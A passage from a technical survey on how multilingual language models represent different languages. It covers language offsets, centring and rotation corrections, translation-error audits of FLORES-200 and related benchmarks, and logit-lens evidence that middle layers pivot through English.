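|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Centred | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Mapped to English | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Centring removed about 30% of the retrieval errors, and the fitted map removed nearly all of them. Much of the misalignment was therefore not a constant offset, even for well-resourced languages. The map could rotate, stretch or flatten the space, so its success does not show which of these changes reduced the errors.

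A second experiment supports this conclusion. A linear classifier identified which of 73 languages a sentence was in from its mBERT vector, with 96.0% accuracy before centring and 85.3% after. With older word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 2.3%, about as good as guessing. The offset contained everything the classifier used in the older vectors, but mBERT also marks language in other ways.

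Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined 88 languages in XLM-R. For each language, they computed the mean hidden state and the directions along which its hidden states varied most, typically 335 out of 768. The mean and these directions define the language's subspace. When they replaced each hidden state with the nearest point in another language's subspace and ran the rest of the model, its predictions became much worse. But when they first moved the other subspace so that it passed through the original language's mean, and did the replacement in the middle layers, predictions were only moderately worse than with the language's own subspace. In layers 6 to 11, once the means were subtracted, the average difference between two languages' subspaces was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

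Chang and colleagues also showed that the offset affects what the model predicts. Adding the difference between two language means to the hidden states made the model predict many more words of the second language. Combining this shift with a projection onto the second language's subspace raised the share of predicted tokens from its vocabulary from 10% to 47% and lowered the original language's share from 75% to 21%.

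Chang and colleagues used web text rather than translations, so two languages could have similar subspaces but use the same directions for different meanings. Their averages over 88 languages could also hide a few that fit badly.

### Offsets in newer models

Most current language models are decoders, which write text one token at a time. Researchers have studied language offsets in decoders mainly as a way to control the output language. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 and two models with extensive Japanese training. They concluded that the switch to the output language changes only a small number of the hidden state's dimensions.

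*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) tested this idea in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, using French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. One version compared the mean final-layer hidden states of 50 English sentences and their translations, and kept the 400 dimensions that differed most, about a tenth of the total. Overwriting these dimensions in a middle layer with scaled values from the target language's mean made the model translate into that language, even though the prompt did not name a target language. Related languages shared many of the dimensions. Chinese and Japanese, for example, had 193 of the 400 in common.

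However, some of the overwritten dimensions probably carry meaning as well as language. As the number of overwritten dimensions rose from 50 to 400, Llama 2 7B wrote in the right language more often, but its translations matched the reference translations less well.

All five languages have plenty of text. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) covers 32 languages, including some with much less. It consists of 70 open-ended questions in each language, and the aim is to make a model answer in a chosen target language. One method adds the difference between the mean hidden states of the two languages. Another simply tells the model, in English, which language to use. The score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is to the question, and 100 is the maximum. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

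| Target language | Adding the difference of means | Instruction in English |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 91.2 | 73.4 |
| Hindi | 90.5 | 52.5 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Kazakh | 42.1 | 63.7 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 80.3 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 68.7 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 33.5 |

Adding the difference of means scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages. The bottom five rows contain its lowest scores, and an instruction worked much better for each of these languages. The model can therefore write Maltese or Georgian to some extent, but adding the constant vector does not bring this out. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, because each mean came from ten million tokens. A constant vector may capture less of what sets these languages apart in the model, and the layer and strength of the intervention may also suit well-resourced languages better.

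For some languages, the offset accounts for most of the distance from English. *Cross-lingual Representation Learning via Centroid Intervention Fusion* (2026) reports distances for 260 English and Hindi sentence pairs in Qwen2.5-7B. The mean English and Hindi vectors were 5.45 apart, and the average distance between an English and a Hindi vector was 5.50. *When Less Language is More* (2025) describes an experiment that removed several language-related directions in the same model, instead of a single vector. Hidden states from different languages moved towards the English ones, most clearly in the middle layers.

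Even where languages lie close together, a sentence's language can still be identified from the hidden states. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Lopo and colleagues did this with a linear classifier, which reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy up to 100) of about 92. A classifier that used only nearest neighbours scored 55 in that layer, compared with 84 in the first layer. The languages had mixed, but some directions in the hidden states still separated them. Lopo and colleagues used such directions to build a vector for each language. Adding the difference between two of these vectors in the middle layer changed the output language.

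### Removing language features from a search model

Offsets cause problems for multilingual search engines, which often turn the query and the documents into vectors and return the documents with the highest cosine similarity to the query. If all Chinese texts share a large offset, a search in Chinese will return unrelated Chinese documents before relevant Arabic ones, just as the strong test fails in the worked example.

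Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, tried to remove this effect with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of features from a large learned set. They applied it to the output of multilingual-e5-large, an encoder built for search, so their results do not cover the middle layers of a decoder. For each of ten high-resource languages, they found the features active in at least 99.9% of its texts, set them to zero, and rebuilt the vector from the rest.

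The first test used 4,880 passages from Belebele, a reading test with the same 488 passages in every language. Each query had ten correct results, one per language. The second test used XQuAD, a similar collection in six languages. Both tests scored the rankings with nDCG@20, which is 1 if all the correct passages come first in the top 20 results.

| Vectors | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.536 | 0.714 |
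| Rebuilt with all features | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| Rebuilt without language features | 0.653 | 0.861 |

Rebuilding the vectors alone hardly changed the results, so the gain came from removing the language features. Chinese improved most, from 0.340 to 0.695 on Belebele, while Russian barely changed (0.274 to 0.277). For Chinese queries, the edit cut the number of wrong Chinese passages in the top 20 from about 17 to about five, and raised the number of correct passages in any language from fewer than three to nearly seven.

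A feature that is active in almost every text of a language behaves much like a constant offset, so deleting it resembles centring. Kim and colleagues compared their method with removing the same dominant directions from all languages, which hardly helped. This comparison leaves open whether plain centring, a common baseline for this kind of search (for example in *SHIFT*, 2026), would have worked as well as their method.

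### What centring leaves behind

After centring, a low-resource language could still be misaligned because the model has rotated the language's meanings, blurred them or failed to separate some of them. Each of these problems would look different in the worked example.

Suppose that the second language's centred vectors are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), a quarter turn from the English ones. Every translation pair then has a cosine of 0, although the distance between the two sentences is the same as in English. A rotation would align the pairs, which centring cannot do. CKA would not detect the misalignment because it is unaffected by offsets and rotations.

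Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, found evidence of such rotations in decoder models. They asked eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, whether 1,500 claims were true, in English and seven other languages. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random true claim a higher score than a random false one. The average was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. They then corrected the hidden states in up to three layers. For each language and layer, they subtracted the language's mean, applied a rotation $R$ and added the English mean. The rotation is the one that brings the centred vectors of one language ($A$) closest to those of their English versions ($B$):

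$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert AR-B\rVert_F$$

The condition $R^\top R=I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged. On claims that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting, the average in the other languages rose to 0.859, closing about three quarters of the gap. The shift alone achieved 43% of the gain and the rotation alone 74%, which add up to more than 100% because their effects overlap. Fitting the rotation to wrongly matched claims lowered the score to 0.621, well below that of the uncorrected models, so the gain depended on matching the meanings.

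A rotation cannot restore a distinction that the model never made. If both sentences of the second language in the worked example had the vector (3.5, 3.5), centring would turn both into (0,0), and no later step could tell them apart. To estimate this kind of loss, Ahmad and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify true claims using the model's hidden states. The classifiers scored 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this difference, which is more than half of the original gap, to weaker representations. Translation errors may explain part of it, since the claims were not originally written in those languages.

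Ahmad and colleagues tested Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, and they expect larger gaps in languages with less text. Their results show that offsets, rotations and lost distinctions can occur together in well-resourced languages, but not how the balance among them changes in low-resource ones.

In English, the nearest neighbours of a sentence about a flood might be about storms and rivers, while in a blurred language some would be about something else. Rotating the whole language would not bring the right neighbours back. Bafna and colleagues measured blurring by counting how many of each text's 20 nearest neighbours within a language matched its neighbours in a strong English model. They trained small encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. In four of them, neighbour overlap and cross-lingual retrieval both worsened as they added languages. The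 other four generally kept plenty of text for the languages tested, and at least one of the measures held steady or improved.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) suggests a reason for the blurring. It compares how different models represent the same English words and attributes their weaker agreement on rare words to noisier vectors. Words in a low-resource language are also rare in training, so their vectors may be noisier too, although the paper did not compare languages.

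### The evidence for low-resource languages

The closest direct evidence comes from *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026), which studies NLLB-200, a translation model from Costa-jussà and colleagues, across 135 languages and 15 pairs of concepts. Subtracting one concept's vector from another's in the same language cancels the offset, because both vectors contain it. The resulting differences matched the average across all languages more closely for high-resource languages (0.89) than for lower-resource ones. A real difference in meaning beyond the offset would produce this pattern. However, the comparison uses single words, so one bad translation has a large effect, and NLLB-200 learned from translated sentence pairs, which ordinary language models do not rely on.

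*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares, across languages, the direction in a model's hidden states associated with its role as an assistant. At every layer, this direction was least similar to its English counterpart in low-resource languages and most similar in high-resource ones. The comparison covers only this direction, so the rest of the space may not follow the same order.

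However, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language and found that CKA between English and Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek or Amharic exceeded the shuffled baseline by 0.39 to 0.58, in the same range as for high-resource languages. The arrangement of meanings in these languages may therefore be largely intact, but single-language models cannot show how a language is represented in a model trained on a hundred others as well.

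No published study appears to separate the offset from the remaining misalignment for low-resource languages in a decoder model. The tools for doing so exist, and a suitable test could use the 2,009 public FLORES-200 sentences:

1. Choose low-resource languages and, for comparison, high-resource ones that are equally distant from English. Use half the sentences to estimate means and rotations and the other half for testing.
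2. Run the strong retrieval test in a middle layer before and after centring. The improvement is the share of the misalignment that the offset explains.
3. Fit a rotation to the centred vectors and repeat the retrieval test. Fit another to wrongly matched sentences as a control.
4. Compare the nearest neighbours of each centred sentence within its language with those of its English version. A rotation cannot change this overlap, so a low value indicates blurring.
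5. Train a linear classifier in each language to recognise something about the content, such as the topic, and compare its accuracy with English. A shortfall suggests that the model has lost distinctions.

The third step needs care because about 1,000 sentence pairs cannot determine a rotation in all 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. Ahmad and colleagues had the same problem with 750 claims, but the dimensions those claims left undetermined accounted for at most 1.7% of the size of a new hidden state. That share could be larger for a language that varies along unusual directions.

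Subspace overlap would be a useful check. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) defines it for two sets of $r$ perpendicular directions, the columns of $B_{\text{en}}$ and $B_\ell$, which could here be the directions along which the centred sentences of each language vary most:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\!\left(B_{\text{en}}^{\top}B_\ell\right)$$

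## Translation quality and translated style in the test sentences

Centring and rotation can correct for where a model places a language, but not for faults in the test sentences. Most parallel test sets, including FLORES-200, started as English text that people or machines then translated. Some translations change the meaning, which lowers the measured alignment. Others follow the English too closely, with copied names, loanwords and English sentence structure. This raises the score, because a model can match such sentences without understanding much of the language. One test set can contain both faults, so a language's score may be too low, too high, or right only because the two errors cancel.

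### How mistranslations limit retrieval accuracy

Suppose that a model would retrieve 90% of correct translations, but that 20% of the test sentences have translations too wrong to recognise. The model can succeed only on the other 80%, so its measured accuracy is about 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. In general, if $a$ is the accuracy on correct translations, $e$ the share of unrecognisable ones and $n$ the number of candidates, the measured accuracy is

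$$R \approx (1-e)\,a + \frac{e}{n}$$

The last term, the chance of picking a mistranslated sentence by luck, adds only 0.2 points here with 100 candidates. Someone who sees 72% would blame the model for all 28 missing points, although translation errors cause 18 of them.

The loss is larger for language pairs that don't include English. If 20% of the sentences in each language are unrecognisable, and the errors fall at random, only 64% of the sentence pairs still match.

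Only severe errors count towards $e$. A translation with a wrong tense or a missing adjective will usually still be closer to its original than to 99 sentences about other things. However, a small change in meaning can slightly lower average cosine similarity and CKA, even if the right sentence remains the nearest.

### Audits of FLORES-200

The 90% quality threshold for FLORES-200 comes from *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), the paper on its predecessor. Many researchers still trust that the translations meet this standard. *XQ-MEval* (2026), for example, describes them as carefully validated by native speakers. But native speakers who later checked the sentences found that quality varied widely between languages.

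The largest check comes from Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*. Volunteers read the translations against the English and corrected whatever they found wrong. The public sentences come in two sets, "dev" (997 sentences) and "devtest" (1,012), and these are the shares that needed at least one correction:

| Language | dev | devtest |
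|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Tsonga | no figure | 8.2% |

These figures include errors ranging from misspellings to sentences with the wrong meaning. In most of the sets, the reviewers changed the equivalent of about a fifth of the words in the sentences they corrected, so most of the faulty translations were probably still recognisable. One Northern Sotho sentence implied that Nadia, a baby born by Caesarean section, had undergone the operation herself. That is a serious error, but a model would probably still match the sentence with its English original.

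The reviewers suspected that many of the Hausa translations were machine-generated, because several wrong word choices also appeared in the output of Google Translate. They corrected 63.4% of the Hausa sentences in dev but only 6.9% in devtest, a gap that is hard to explain by quality alone. They rewrote the corrected devtest sentences much more heavily, so they may have fixed only the worst ones in that set. The choice of set could therefore affect a language's score. Kargaran and colleagues used the first 100 devtest sentences for their MEXA scores, while Liu and Niehues used all of dev.

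*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) recorded how severe the translation errors were in FLORES+, the current version of the FLORES corpus. One native speaker per language judged the first 50 dev sentences. An error was "critical" if it made the translation incomprehensible or lost the essence of the message.

| Language | Correct (of 50) | Critical error (of 50) | Quality score |
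|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40% |

If the sentences with critical errors are the unrecognisable ones, even a perfect model could retrieve only about 74% of the Jinghpaw sentences, compared with 98% of the South Azerbaijani ones. One original sentence described police asking protesters to move back onto the pavement, but its Jinghpaw translation says people were told to tidy up the houses that blocked the road. Most of the South Azerbaijani errors were in spelling, often involving an invisible character that separates certain letters. These errors leave the meaning intact but can change how the model splits words into tokens.

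The audit used 50 sentences and one judge per language, so these rates are rough. The true rate of critical errors in Jinghpaw could be from about 16% to 40%. The quality scores are also not directly comparable with the 90% threshold, because the description of the original corpus gives no formula and Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own. Still, the audit shows that a low-resource language can have better translations than Japanese, at least as measured by critical errors.

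Smaller checks found similar faults. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a linguist examined more than half of the Yorùbá text in FLORES-101 and found misspellings, wrong tone marks and loanwords that did not follow Yorùbá spelling. The check did not cover meaning. *BURMESE-SAN* (2026) reports that the Burmese versions of FLORES+ and the reading test Belebele contain mistranslations and word-for-word translations that often lose the meaning.

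Errors in reading tests can also mislead researchers. *Can you map it to English?* describes experiments that compare how well questions align with English when a model answers them correctly in another language and when it gets them wrong. A mistranslation can both lower a question's similarity to English and lead to a wrong answer, so low similarity and wrong answers would be correlated even if the model understood the language perfectly.

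### Translationese

Even an accurate translation can read differently from text originally written in the language. Translators tend to simplify, spell out what the original implied, choose conventional wording and carry over patterns from the source language. These traits are called translationese. They matter for alignment because in most test sets the English text is original and the text in every other language is translated, so comparing English with Swahili also compares original with translated text.

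Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed how large this effect can be in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. They used XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators had translated the English pairs into 14 other languages, working on the two sentences of each pair separately. The same English word could therefore be translated differently in each sentence, which reduced the word overlap between them. Models trained on English examples use this overlap as a clue that one sentence implies the other. In the translated languages, the model XLM-R chose "implies" in only 27% of cases, although the correct share was a third.

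To address this, Artetxe and colleagues translated the English training examples into Finnish and back, then trained the model on the resulting paraphrases, which had the same kind of irregularities. Average accuracy over all 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%, although accuracy in English fell slightly.

Artetxe and colleagues also built a new test set in Spanish and had translators turn it into English. Although XLM-R was trained on the original English examples, it scored higher on the Spanish originals (81.0%) than on their English translations (77.5%). Training on the paraphrases raised the score on the English translations to 78.8% but made no real difference to the Spanish score. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much accuracy models lose when moving from English to other languages.

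They studied classification, but the same confusion could arise in hidden states. The mean vector of the Swahili sentences in FLORES-200 may include a component for translated text as well as one for Swahili. Researchers could check this by translating the English sentences into Finnish and back, and measuring how far the sentences' vectors move.

### Copied names and loanwords

When a literal translation leaves English words in a sentence, they can make it easier to match to the English original. Northern Sotho has its own terms for "pavement", but the FLORES translation used "pabamente". The Tsonga translation of "Type 1 diabetes" kept the words "Type 1". Shared names may have had the same effect for Bambara in Llama 2 7B.

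Taguchi and colleagues tested how much names alone can contribute to scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They made fake translations that consisted only of the names in each English sentence plus filler words. Every language with a Latin script scored above zero, but the average was only 0.29, apparently on a scale up to 100, and the filler words lowered it. The experiment shows that FLORES+ contains many names, but it does not measure how much they help retrieval, where one distinctive name may be enough.

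Correcting a translation can strengthen this clue. The original Hausa text had a word-by-word translation of "Planned Parenthood", an American health organisation, and the corrected text restores the English name. The new sentence is better Hausa, but a model that has learned no Hausa can also match it more easily. A higher score after correction would therefore not prove that the mistranslation had hidden the model's ability in Hausa.

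Mislabelled text can inflate scores in a similar way. Users of FLORES-200 complained that the sentences in four Arabic dialects, including Moroccan, were nearly identical to Standard Arabic. A model that knows only Standard Arabic would score well on these "Moroccan" sentences.

The same problem affects tests of knowledge and reasoning. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) examines Chinese tests translated from English and warns that models may score partly by recognising English cues that survive translation. It estimates the size of this effect only indirectly.

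### Translation errors in low-resource benchmarks

Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) found in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* that mistranslation was a bigger problem than style for low-resource languages. They had native speakers label 200 random XNLI pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu, and compared the answers with the labels carried over from English. The two matched for 90.5% of the pairs in English, 66.5% in Hindi and 60% in Urdu. Agreement was higher for new machine translations from English, at 80% in Hindi and 71% in Urdu. In one Urdu pair, "a pretty scary day" had been translated as a beautiful day.

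Retrieval accuracy in Urdu could still exceed 60%, because a sentence about a beautiful day is closer to one about a scary day than to most other sentences, even though the relation between the two sentences of the pair has changed.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested XLM-R on the human translations and on machine translations of the same English text. Its accuracy was 89.2% in English. Accuracy was higher on the machine translations than on the human ones, rising from 75.6% to 82.9% in Urdu, from 74.7% to 78.9% in Swahili, and from 84.5% to 86.6% in French. The gap with English shrank by more than half for Urdu and by less than a third for Swahili.

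They also report a much smaller gap for Swahili, 3.8 points, but they measured it on text translated into Swahili and back into English, so it no longer tests Swahili. Literal wording may explain part of the other gains. Machine translations matched the English more closely word for word, which may make them easier for a model trained on English examples.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in newer models, using school-style questions that DeepL had translated into official EU languages. It used language models to mark errors in the translations and compared how eight models answered the same questions in English and in translation. Accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower when the translation had an error, after controlling for whether the model answered the English version correctly. One of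 the error-marking models flagged errors in the questions behind 63% of the translated answers, which works out to an overall loss of about 4.3 points.

The ranking of the eight models hardly changed. Translation errors therefore do less harm to comparisons between models than to comparisons between languages, and studies of cross-lingual alignment compare languages. The result is only a correlation, and it may not hold for low-resource languages outside the EU, for which translation systems are weaker.

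### Alternatives to FLORES-200

The Bible covers far more languages. One collection has translations in over 1,600 languages and is the only parallel text for several of them, according to *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages* (2024). Kargaran and colleagues assembled 103 verses in 1,401 language-script combinations. Because the Bible was not written in English, the English side is also a translation, which removes one source of bias. But models have often memorised verses, and the Bible's subject matter and style are far from everyday language.

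Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences that volunteers translate, has more ordinary content, but its coverage is very uneven and its labels are unreliable. Liu and Niehues ran a language detector on its Serbian sentences, found that many were not Serbian, and left Serbian out of the alignment data.

Machine translation, which Sin and colleagues used for their Marathi and Malayalam phrases, is cheap and available for many languages, but it is least reliable for those in which the system has seen little text. It also tends to be more literal than human translation, so it can produce mistranslations and translated style at once. Having people correct the output helps but can introduce other errors. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, had native speakers correct machine translations in a spreadsheet. Some corrections ended up in the wrong rows, which in a retrieval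 test is as bad as a complete mistranslation.

Text originally written in a low-resource language avoids translationese on that side, but it must be translated into English to serve as a parallel test. It is also scarce and may cover a narrow range of topics. For Jinghpaw, Taguchi and colleagues used folktales, historical narratives and dialogues with English translations. A translation model from the NLLB project scored 13.95 BLEU from Jinghpaw into English on FLORES+ and 2.29 on the narratives. After training on other narratives from the same collection, it scored 12.95 on the test narratives, but its FLORES+ score fell to 5.48.

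Some of this improvement may come from learning the style of one collection, but how well a language appears to be covered still depends on the kind of text. FLORES+ also contains topics for which some languages have no settled words. The Jinghpaw judge knew of no accepted term for "pit stop" in motor racing, and Jinghpaw has no native word for "spring" because the region does not have four seasons.

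*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) ranked 29 models on DeepL translations of an English knowledge test and on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The rankings agreed closely where both tests covered general school subjects (a rank correlation of up to 0.89) but much less for the test of facts about Sweden (0.51). That test was the only one with open questions, so the format may account for part of the difference. FLORES-200 may likewise be a fair test of general content but a poor test of how people use a language at home.

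### Which gaps are large enough

French scores about 100% on MEXA in both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 3.1 8B scores only 22% on Zulu and 5% on Amharic. If translation errors were the only cause of these lower scores, 78% of the Zulu sentences and 95% of the Amharic ones would have to be unrecognisable. The reviewers corrected 22.3% of the Zulu devtest sentences. Even if all of these had been unrecognisable, excluding them would raise Zulu's score only to about 28%, so translation errors cannot explain most of the gap with French.

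Comparing two models on the same sentences gives a second check without an audit. Gemma 2 9B matched 84% of the Telugu sentences, so at least 84% of the translations must be recognisable. Llama 3.1 8B matched only 43%, and bad translations cannot explain the difference. The same argument applies to Amharic (52% against 5%) and Sinhala (61% against 30%). Copied names don't undermine it, because both models saw the same names.

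The gaps in Gemma 2 9B are less certain. Urdu and Bengali score 10 or 11 points below French, and Telugu scores 16 points below it. These gaps are within the range of known translation error rates and not far above the chance variation with 100 sentences. Correcting for translation errors could raise Zulu's score from 60% to at most about 77%, so a gap of more than 20 points should remain. For translation errors to explain the gaps in Sinhala and Amharic, 39% and 48% of their translations would have to be unrecognisable, compared with 26% in Jinghpaw. Those two gaps are probably real, but confirming this would require an audit of the sentences.

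Liu and Niehues found that low-resource languages reach less than half of the average retrieval accuracy. Translation errors could account for a substantial part of this gap, but not all of it. If all of these languages were as badly translated as Jinghpaw, accuracy would fall by 26% in pairs with a well-translated language and by 45% in pairs of two low-resource languages.

Bad translations can more easily explain differences in correlation. If a share $e$ of the sentence pairs is unrelated, the neuron-wise correlation that Wilie and colleagues used falls to roughly $1-e$ times its true value. If 20% of the pairs are unrelated, a true correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.48. Their finding that only some groups of languages exceed 0.5 in Aya Expanse could therefore be partly due to bad translations.

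We can't tell from an error rate whether the scores of languages in Latin script are too high. Abdulmumin and colleagues have published their corrected sentences, so researchers could score a model on the old and new Zulu versions and see how much the errors lower its score. They should also repeat the test with the names removed, because the Zulu corrections restore names such as "Whitehall", which would make matching easier even for a model that knows no Zulu.

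## What the logit lens shows for low-resource input

Similarity scores depend on parallel sentences, so a faulty translation can make a language look badly aligned. The logit lens needs only a prompt with a known one-word answer. Researchers take a hidden state from a middle layer, convert it into words as if it came from the last layer, and check which language the words belong to. In models trained mostly on English text, the answer usually appears in English in the middle layers, even when neither the prompt nor the expected answer is in English. Tests on Estonian, Malayalam and Tamil found the same pattern. However, the method is least reliable for low-resource languages, because their words rarely exist as single tokens.

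### From a hidden state to a language score

A model gets its next-token probabilities from the dot products of the final hidden state with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Hidden states have the same number of dimensions after every layer, so researchers can apply this step early. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist proposed the idea in 2020. For token $w$ and layer $m$, the probability is

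$$P_m(w)=\frac{e^{\,u_w\cdot h_m}}{\sum_{w'}e^{\,u_{w'}\cdot h_m}}$$

Here $h_m$ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token after layer $m$, with the same rescaling the model applies before its output step, and $u_w$ is the output vector of token $w$. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At the last layer, $P_m$ is the model's actual prediction.

These probabilities do not identify a language, because many tokens belong to several. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used prompts with one obvious answer and added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the answer in a given language $\ell$:

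$$S_\ell(m)=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{Start}(\ell)}P_m(w)$$

For the answer "flower", the set $\text{Start}(\text{English})$ contains "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space. The researchers left out words whose translation begins with the same token as the English word, as the French "photographier" does. The scores of two languages need not add up to 1, because most of the probability may be on tokens that don't begin the answer in either language.

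### English words in the middle layers of Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of its training text and Chinese 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens. They gave the models three tasks:

- In the translation task, the prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur". German and Russian also served as input languages.
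- In the cloze task, the model had to supply the missing word in a sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens.
- In the repetition task, it only had to copy a word.

For Chinese, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the two probabilities directly.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then fell, and the Chinese word became the more probable of the two in about the last five layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, English dominated from layer 41 to 70 and Chinese from layer 71 to 80. German, French and Russian answers followed the same pattern, as did Chinese answers in another model, Mistral 7B.

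The repetition task gave a different result for Chinese, whose probability rose together with that of English or ahead of it. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization is the reason. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The detour through English may be more pronounced for languages with few tokens of their own.

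### A concept space closer to English

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that English output vectors lie closer to these concepts than those of other languages do because the model has seen much more English. They reject the interpretation that the model translates the question into English, processes it in English and translates the answer back.

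An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden-state space has one direction for the concept of a flower, one for English and one for Chinese. The output vector of the English word has a component of 0.8 along the concept and 0.6 along English, and that of the Chinese word has 0.4 along the concept and 0.92 along Chinese. A hidden state that contains only the concept, with a length of 5, has a dot product of 4 with the English word and 2 with the Chinese word. The lens therefore makes the English word $e^{4-2}\approx 7.4$ times as probable as the Chinese one, although the hidden state has no English component. If the late layers add a Chinese component of 3, the dot product with the Chinese word rises to 2 + 2.76 = 4.76, which is higher than the English word's 4.

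Wendler and colleagues support their reading with a measure called token energy, which compares a hidden state $h$ with the output vectors of all $V$ tokens:

$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{w}\cos^2(h,u_w)}{\frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{w,w'}\cos^2(u_w,u_{w'})}$$

Token energy is low when most of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens output. So even while the output was almost entirely English, most of the hidden state had little to do with any word. That part may contain information about the context or the target language, which the lens cannot decode.

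Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, come closer to the literal reading. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked, for every word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the lens output of the earlier layers. It often did for nouns and verbs. It appeared much less often for function words such as "du" and "le", at least in Llama 3.1 70B and Aya 23 35B.

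They also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose content words in a space centred on English. But the result would also fit a neutral space if the models represent English best and so produce the cleanest topic vectors from English sentences.

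### Models with other training mixes

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominates the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should give different results. Zhong and colleagues tested this with two Japanese models, Swallow and LLM-jp. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared three models on translation between 13 languages. The first three rows of the table show results for Japanese answers, and the last three show results for translation from English into Chinese.

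| Model | Training text | Language of the middle-layer words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2, then 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp 13B | 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese | mostly Japanese |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mainly English, about 8% other languages | English |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | Llama 2, then large Chinese collections | Chinese |
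| Aya 23 8B | balanced text in many languages | English first, with Japanese and others |

The last three rows are from a task with English input words, so some of the English in the middle layers may be left over from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by using French input.

The tests also covered answers in French and Chinese, which had no listed share in the training text of either Japanese model. In LLM-jp, the middle-layer words were more often Japanese when the answer was Chinese, and more often English when the answer was French. They tended to be in the well-resourced language closest to the target, although Swallow did not fit this pattern when translating between French and Chinese. For a low-resource language, the pivot may therefore be a related, well-resourced language instead of English, if the model has learned enough of it.

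The language of the middle layers may also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked the models a small set of questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as which month the school year begins in Japan. The middle layers gave answers that fit the culture of the pivot language, and in later layers the answers shifted towards the culture of the target language.

Schut and colleagues report that, in open-ended writing, the share of Mandarin words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B. Mandarin avoids a problem with the European languages, where a word such as the Dutch "water" is spelled as in English and could count as either. The ranking of the models suggests that training on more languages reduces routing through English. However, Mixtral and Llama 3.1 differ in how much French and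 German they route through English, although both were trained on plenty of text in those languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that a model's size may matter too.

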